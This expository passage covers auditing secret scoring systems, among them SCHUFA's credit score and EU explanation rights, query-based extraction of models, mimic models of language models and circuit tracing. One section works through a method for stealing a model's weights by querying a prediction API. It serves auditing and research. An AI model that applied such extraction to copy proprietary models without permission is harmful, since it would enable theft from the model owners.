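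The CJEU held that the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation. One acceptable method may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

This judgment fits the distinction between the two kinds of black box. If a bureau published a formula made of hundreds of decision trees, the model would no longer be secret, but it would be too complex to follow. A readable model with high fidelity might be a better explanation, but the bureau would have to show that it describes the procedure *actually applied*. A mimic that matches the scores but relies on different features would not obviously meet that standard.

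A credit bureau also cannot withhold an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a bureau that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must show the material privately to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the customer's right against the bureau's interest and decides what the customer may see.

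These rights help an individual more than an auditor. A customer can learn about her own score, but not other people's scores or who defaulted. If many customers learned how changes to their data would affect their results, though, they could pool the answers to give an investigator a limited form of query access, although the bureau would have chosen the questions.

### The score SCHUFA published

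SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). The score is the sum of points from twelve criteria and indicates how creditworthy a person is. Missed payments, court payment orders and loans that a bank has cancelled affect the total. SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name are not among the criteria, according to the consumer finance publication Biallo (2026). *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that people can see the criteria and work out their own score.

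This has the same form as the additive model in the letting example, but with points instead of euros. It is also close to what Rudin recommends, because the readable model produces the score rather than explaining another model's score.

The older scores remain much less open. On its website, SCHUFA describes their inputs only as broad types of data, such as past payment defaults and the use of credit. Elsewhere, it says that it uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting and has disclosed these methods to the data protection authority. If the file contained the inputs, an additive mimic could closely copy a logistic regression that has no interaction terms, but it might miss interactions in the boosted trees.

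In 2026, SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new score, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using it by the end of the year. SCHUFA allows banks until the end of 2028 to switch because they generally need their supervisor's approval first.

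During this transition, a customer can calculate her new score exactly and still lose a contract because of an old one. Before the launch, SCHUFA postponed its explanation tool to early 2026, but BIIA (2025), a trade association for the business information industry, reported that the first banks and companies were already using the new score. Their customers could not yet read it.

Disclosure explains the formula much better than OpenSCHUFA could. With enough donated records showing all twelve criteria, an additive mimic might have recovered the points, as it recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 for the stop-and-frisk score. But the investigator would not have known in advance which twelve facts to collect. A published formula shows which facts are used, and one person can check it against her own record without waiting for 2,800 others to donate theirs.

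The formula alone does not show whether the points are fair or accurate. If moving house lowered a score by 50 points, for example, only repayment records could show whether people who move default often enough to justify the deduction. Leaving age out of the criteria does not answer the donors' question about age either. A criterion that rewarded people for having had a bank account for a long time would favour older customers, much as the questions about jobs in COMPAS can stand in for social position. Records from donors who gave their age could still reveal such a pattern after the formula was public.

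### When the owner supplies the explanation

SCHUFA has also offered a score simulator, which Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, describes as a way to retrace a score from a few criteria. The simulator is closer to a mimic than the new points table is, because it simplifies scores that SCHUFA calculates in another way. The difference matters when deciding how far to trust an explanation. Customers and banks have reason to find errors in a points table because those errors change people's actual scores, whereas errors in a simulator change only what people believe about their scores.

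SCHUFA advertises its transparent score to business customers as a way to increase acceptance among their own customers and build trust in their risk processes. An auditor wants to find out whether the score deserves that trust. SCHUFA's explanation can be accurate despite its commercial interest, and a company that publishes its formula risks embarrassment. But a company that supplies a mimic of its own model also chooses which features the mimic shows, which cases to test it on and how much error to accept. Researchers have found that a mimic can seem to match a model and still look fairer than the model.

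In June 2026, three months after SCHUFA launched its new scoring, vzbv published a report on consumer complaints about how transparent and understandable it was. Anyone who doubts the points table can add up their own points and compare the total with the score SCHUFA reports. Checking a simulator is harder, because it takes real scores from many people whom the simulator's owner did not select. OpenSCHUFA's donated records, though incomplete, provided such scores.

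## Commercial models that answer queries, including language models

OpenSCHUFA's volunteers donated scores that SCHUFA had already calculated, and nobody could get a score for an invented person. Other companies let customers query their models, usually for a small fee, and an investigator can sometimes use the answers to recover a secret model exactly.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed how to copy a model by querying it. They studied services from companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML that trained a model on a user's data and then answered queries about new cases. Some services let the user charge other people for predictions. The researchers were worried about theft, and their online attacks targeted only models in their own accounts. An auditor could send the same queries to find out how a model works.

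### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

Suppose the letting company uses a logistic regression to estimate the probability $p$ that a tenant will pay late. The features are the tenant's debts, $x_1$, and rent arrears, $x_2$, both in thousands of euros, and a constant plus a weighted sum of them gives the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Only the company knows $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The investigator chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and receives $p$, so each query gives her one linear equation in the three unknowns.

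| Debts | Arrears | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 | $b=-2.0$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $b+w_1=-1.5$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2315 | −1.2 | $b+w_2=-1.2$ |

The weights are therefore 0.5 for debts and 0.8 for arrears, and she can now calculate every tenant's score herself. For debts of 2 and arrears of 3, the log-odds are −2 + 1 + 2.4 = 1.4 and the probability is 0.802. A fourth query for that tenant would test her assumption that the model is a logistic regression on these two features, since any other probability would rule it out.

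Any three cases will work unless they lie on a straight line. If debts and arrears were equal in every query, she would learn only that the two weights add up to 1.3, much as the bicycle records could not separate the effects of the two temperatures.

The model has one weight for each of its $d$ features, plus a constant, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to copy it. The number of queries does not depend on how many records the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Their copies gave the same answer as the original on every test case, with probabilities that differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents.

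### Rounded answers and bare labels

Rounding makes the equations slightly wrong. If the letting company returned two decimal places (0.12, 0.18 and 0.23), the calculated weights would be 0.48 and 0.78. With one decimal place (0.1, 0.2 and 0.2), both would be 0.81, and arrears would seem to matter no more than debts. For models that choose between several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not hinder recovery. Rounding to two or three places did hinder it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone.

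Suppose the company returns only "accept" or "reject", and rejects anyone with a probability above 50%, where the log-odds cross zero. All three queries in the table would return "accept", so the investigator has to find the points where the answer changes, which are debts of 4,000 with no arrears and arrears of 2,500 with no debts. If she starts with a range of 10,000 euros and halves it with each query, she needs about 14 queries to find one of these points to the nearest euro.

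The two points show that arrears count 1.6 times as much as debts, but not how steeply the risk rises, because doubling the constant and both weights would not change any answer.

Tramèr and colleagues tested an existing method that searches for such points. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as were needed with exact probabilities. They also retrained a copy in rounds, each time querying the model on the cases the current copy was least certain about. The copy reached over 99% agreement with the model after 827 queries on average.

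### Why audit data rarely gives an exact copy

The maker of COMPAS also describes it as a logistic regression. If it accepted queries and returned exact probabilities, a few dozen queries would probably be enough to recover the model. The mimic models fitted to data on thousands of real defendants did not come close to recovering it.

Audit data can also provide $d+1$ equations, but only if the file contains every input and the exact scores, as it did for the stop-and-frisk weapon score. The data for the COMPAS mimics met neither condition. The services in the 2016 study told customers which inputs a model expected, so the attackers were not missing any features.

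By default, Amazon sorted each numeric input into a bin, such as ages 30 to 39, and gave each bin its own weight, so the model's features differed from the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found the bins' edges by changing one number until the output jumped. On an income dataset, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

### Recovering trees and neural networks

A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for the questions on the path to each leaf. BigML's trees returned a confidence figure with each prediction, and the combination often differed from leaf to leaf, so the researchers used it to identify the leaf a case had reached. They then changed one feature at a time and searched for the value at which the leaf changed, which gave them the thresholds of the questions on the path. Each new leaf gave them another starting point. BigML also accepted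 cases with blank entries. A case stopped at the first question about a blank entry, so the researchers could work down from the top of the tree.

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" recovered every path of a 26-leaf decision tree for credit scoring in 1,150 queries and under eleven minutes. Trepan also sends queries, but it doesn't use confidence values and builds its own tree, which only approximates the model it queries.

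Recovering a small neural network was harder. The network had 2,225 weights, and after 11,125 queries the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.96% of test cases. Queries can therefore be used to reproduce a secret model, but the copy is as hard to read as the original, so someone who wants to understand a complex model must still fit something simpler to it.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and an analyst each made such copies of 32 clinical models. The language model used only queries, and its copies were usually closer to the originals. Their log-odds differed from the originals' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's copies. The language model did worst on neural networks, where the gap of 0.269 would turn a 10% risk into 12.7%.

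Even for the neural network it copied least well, its copies accounted for an average of 92.3% of the variation in the original's outputs (an R² of 0.923).

Owners may want to prevent this kind of copying while still explaining individual decisions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes a way to give customers faithful explanations that are less useful for reconstructing the model. Such a defence would also hinder outside auditors, because their queries look the same as an attacker's.

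### Text has no named features

Commercial language models, which write text in response to a user's prompt, are both complex and secret. Copying one weight by weight would be impractical, and people still couldn't interpret the copy. Copying the small network took five queries per weight. At that rate, copying a model with 70 billion weights, such as the larger versions of Meta's Llama, would take 350 billion queries.

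A readable mimic needs features, and a prompt isn't already divided into them. A loan record has a column for income, but a job application mixes experience, tone and spelling in the same text. The investigator has to choose the features, and the mimic cannot assign an effect to anything she leaves out. She might write the texts herself from a table of facts, treat every word or sentence as a feature, or describe the features in plain language.

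### Invented job applicants

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that a European freelance marketplace was using. The researchers wrote the texts themselves. They combined realistic values for features such as skills, years of experience, daily rate, reputation and first name into 10,800 profiles. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model, in French, to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale.

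This gave 172,800 pairs. The researchers had the model score each pair three times, and the score varied for only 2.48% of them.

In this design the features are uncorrelated, because each value of one appears equally often with every value of the others. This makes their effects easy to separate by regression. It would be harder with real applicants, whose daily rates tend to rise with experience. A weighted sum of the features had an R² of 0.90. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the sum was typically off by about 0.4 points.

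Hoffmann and colleagues did not calculate the R² on held-out cases and do not treat it as a measure of predictive accuracy. The regression had so many cases and so few weights that it could hardly have overfitted, so it would probably fit the scores of unseen profiles of the same type about as well. It might match the model's scores less closely on real profiles, which are messier.

The largest deductions were for too little experience and for having done no work on the platform. Gender, ethnicity and education had little effect on average. But signs of competence counted differently for different groups, and an average effect near zero hides such interactions.

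The grid has no Arabic women's names, because they were very rare among the marketplace's developers, so the study has no result for Arabic women. The profiles also did not vary in writing style, so the regression could not show whether the model penalised clumsy French.

For *Need or Reputation?* (2026), researchers asked five families of language models to choose between a doctoral candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, and fitted logistic regressions to the choices. The order of the options, an apparently minor feature, had a significant effect in all three regressions. If the professor had always come last, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of position for an effect of rank. GPT chose the doctoral candidate in all but one decision, so there was almost no variation for a separate regression to explain.

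### Words and sentences as features

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing facts in advance by treating each word or sentence of a prompt as a feature that is either present or masked. The method replaces some of these features with a placeholder, records how the output changes, and repeats this with other selections. The output has to be a number. For a film review, it is the model's score for "positive". For a written answer, it reflects how likely the model still is to produce the answer it gave to the full text.

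One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the scores were as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | "fails" present | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" present | +2 | −2 |
| "never" masked | −2 | +2 |

Each word has an average effect of zero, so an additive mimic predicts zero every time. One joint term for the pair reproduces all four scores. It is +2 when an even number of the two words is present and −2 when the number is odd. The mimic in SPEX is a sum of such terms,

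$$\hat f=\sum_K F_K\,(-1)^{n_K}$$

where $K$ is a set of words, $F_K$ is its weight, and $n_K$ is the number of its words that are present.

A text of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ possible sets of words, far too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets matter and finds them in three steps.

1. It chooses selections of words that divide the sets into groups, and works out the total weight of each group from the model's outputs. Because few sets matter, most groups contain at most one important set.
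2. It repeats the queries with some words switched from present to masked or the reverse. Switching an odd number of a set's words reverses the sign of its weight, so the pattern of signs shows which words belong to the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages from noisy radio signals, decides which words to switch and corrects for interference from weaker sets.
3. It subtracts the sets that it has found and searches again.

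Kang and colleagues tested each mimic on 10,000 random maskings of the same text. The next table gives the average R² for SPEX and for the best linear mimic, which has no joint terms.

| Text | Features | Number of features | SPEX | Best linear mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | Words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles | Sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
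| Questions about several articles | Sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Joint terms help most on the shorter question texts, where the answer may depend on combining two sentences. On the longest reviews, the mimic needed only about 82 terms on average, fewer than one for every ten words. But on questions about a paragraph, it failed to explain over 40% of the variation. Random masking removes about half of the words, so R² mostly measures how well the mimic predicts the model's response to fragments that no user would write. Each mimic also describes only one prompt, so an investigator would need many mimics to find a general pattern.

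The teachers in the table were small open models, but Kang and colleagues also tried a commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave it a changed version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever is therefore pointless, yet the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle.

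SPEX used about 16,000 to 43,000 maskings per text in its main tests. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a set of words matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. They fit boosted trees to the model's outputs and extract the important sets from the trees. About 200 terms match the fidelity of the full set, but a list that long for one prompt is still slow to read, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that people need better ways to display such results.

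### Principles in plain language

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate the features. From pairs of texts and a record of which one somebody preferred, the model produces principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices. The best form a short list, or constitution. A language model then applies the list to new pairs to test it.

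In one experiment, the researchers reversed people's real preferences so that a language model's default choices would predict them poorly. They derived principles from 324 pairs and tested them on another 324. GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed choices with the principles and 34% without them. Guessing would match 50%, so the principles captured some of the pattern in the reversed choices but left much of it unexplained.

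The teachers here were mostly people, but the method would work the same way on a commercial model's choices. Its weakness is that the principles don't make predictions by themselves. The complete mimic consists of the principles and the language model that applies them, whose workings nobody can read. In an earlier run with fewer pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with principles that had helped GPT-4o.

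The teacher in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) is a language model that judges whether texts are harmful. The method produced short sets of rules that were highly faithful to these judgments, but participants in a user study struggled to understand the rules. Compared with a baseline method, the rules improved people's understanding only marginally, although people found them significantly more useful. High fidelity and user satisfaction are therefore not enough to show that an explanation works.

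### Services that return only text

SPEX could work on GPT-4o mini because OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its most likely next words. Subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True" gives the log-odds, the same quantity that makes a logistic regression easy to solve. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), most commercial services return at best a few log-probabilities, and the Claude and GPT-5 families return none. Without them, an investigator is in the same position as someone who receives only "accept" or "reject" from a scoring system.

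If the model's answers vary from run to run, she can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A SPEX-style study of one prompt with 20,000 maskings, each repeated 100 times, would take two million queries. Studies such as Hoffmann's avoid this repetition by having the model write down a score.

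### Replacing parts of the network

All these mimics copy the relationship between a model's inputs and its outputs. Researchers with access to the weights can instead build a readable copy of the calculation that turns one into the other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. The MLP is hard to interpret because each concept is usually spread over many of its units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier studied a substitute called a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its own units at a time. Researchers can often work out what a transcoder's units represent.

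Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the transcoder takes the input to the MLP at each layer and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The researchers replace the MLPs with these predictions to build a replacement model. For a given prompt, they also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The transcoder's units then affect one another linearly, so the researchers can add up the contributions and draw a graph of how the model reached its output.

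Researchers cannot train or test a transcoder through a commercial service that only answers queries, because both steps require the model's weights. They train the transcoder on recorded inputs and outputs of each MLP, and they test it by substituting it for the MLP in the running model.

The copy is far from exact. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of prompts, according to the summary of the paper in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. To study a particular prompt, researchers can add each layer's remaining error back in. Goodfire calls the result a local replacement model. Its output matches the original's only because the researchers have put back the part the transcoder did not capture, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. The corrections are also as hard to interpret as the MLPs were.

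A replacement can also produce the right output by the wrong steps. Suppose a network infers from a flat's postcode that the flat is in the city centre, and raises the rent for that reason. A replacement that goes straight from the postcode to the higher rent gives the same answer but leaves out the middle step. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this fault in a toy model whose true calculation is known. It finds that the usual penalty for using many units can encourage the fault, and reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

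Researchers can use the public program *circuit-tracer* to check a graph by changing one of the units and watching the output. If the city-centre unit exists and matters, altering it should change the rent even though the postcode stays the same. A model that only mimics inputs and outputs could not reveal this step, because the location is neither. The transcoder learns the features, so researchers don't have to list them in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each one means.

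But a graph describes one prompt, whereas Hoffmann's regression estimates average effects over 172,800 pairs. A company that wanted to know whether its model treats applicants fairly would start with the regression, and might then use a graph to investigate a pattern in the results. Butler and colleagues similarly say that their method shows which combinations of inputs matter, and that researchers can then look inside the network to learn how the model uses them.

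### Studying an open model instead

Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, describes replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups. Outsiders can do such work on models whose weights are public, so an auditor might hope to study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one.

Chlenski and colleagues tested part of this idea on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used yes/no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and measured how much each removal changed a model's log-odds. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the median squared correlation was 0.67 for the log-odds on the full questions but only 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Two models could therefore give similar answers while depending on different sentences.

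The squared correlation between the answers of one version of Llama and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all questions. When the questions were split by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models telling true statements from false ones, and less from being confident about the same questions.

Attention patterns in an open model predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed another model's answer, even though the patterns were very similar from one open model to another, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. Removing sentences from the closed model's own prompts shows directly which ones change its answer, and requires only queries and a usable output. To see the steps between prompt and answer, an outside auditor would need the owner's permission to work with the weights.
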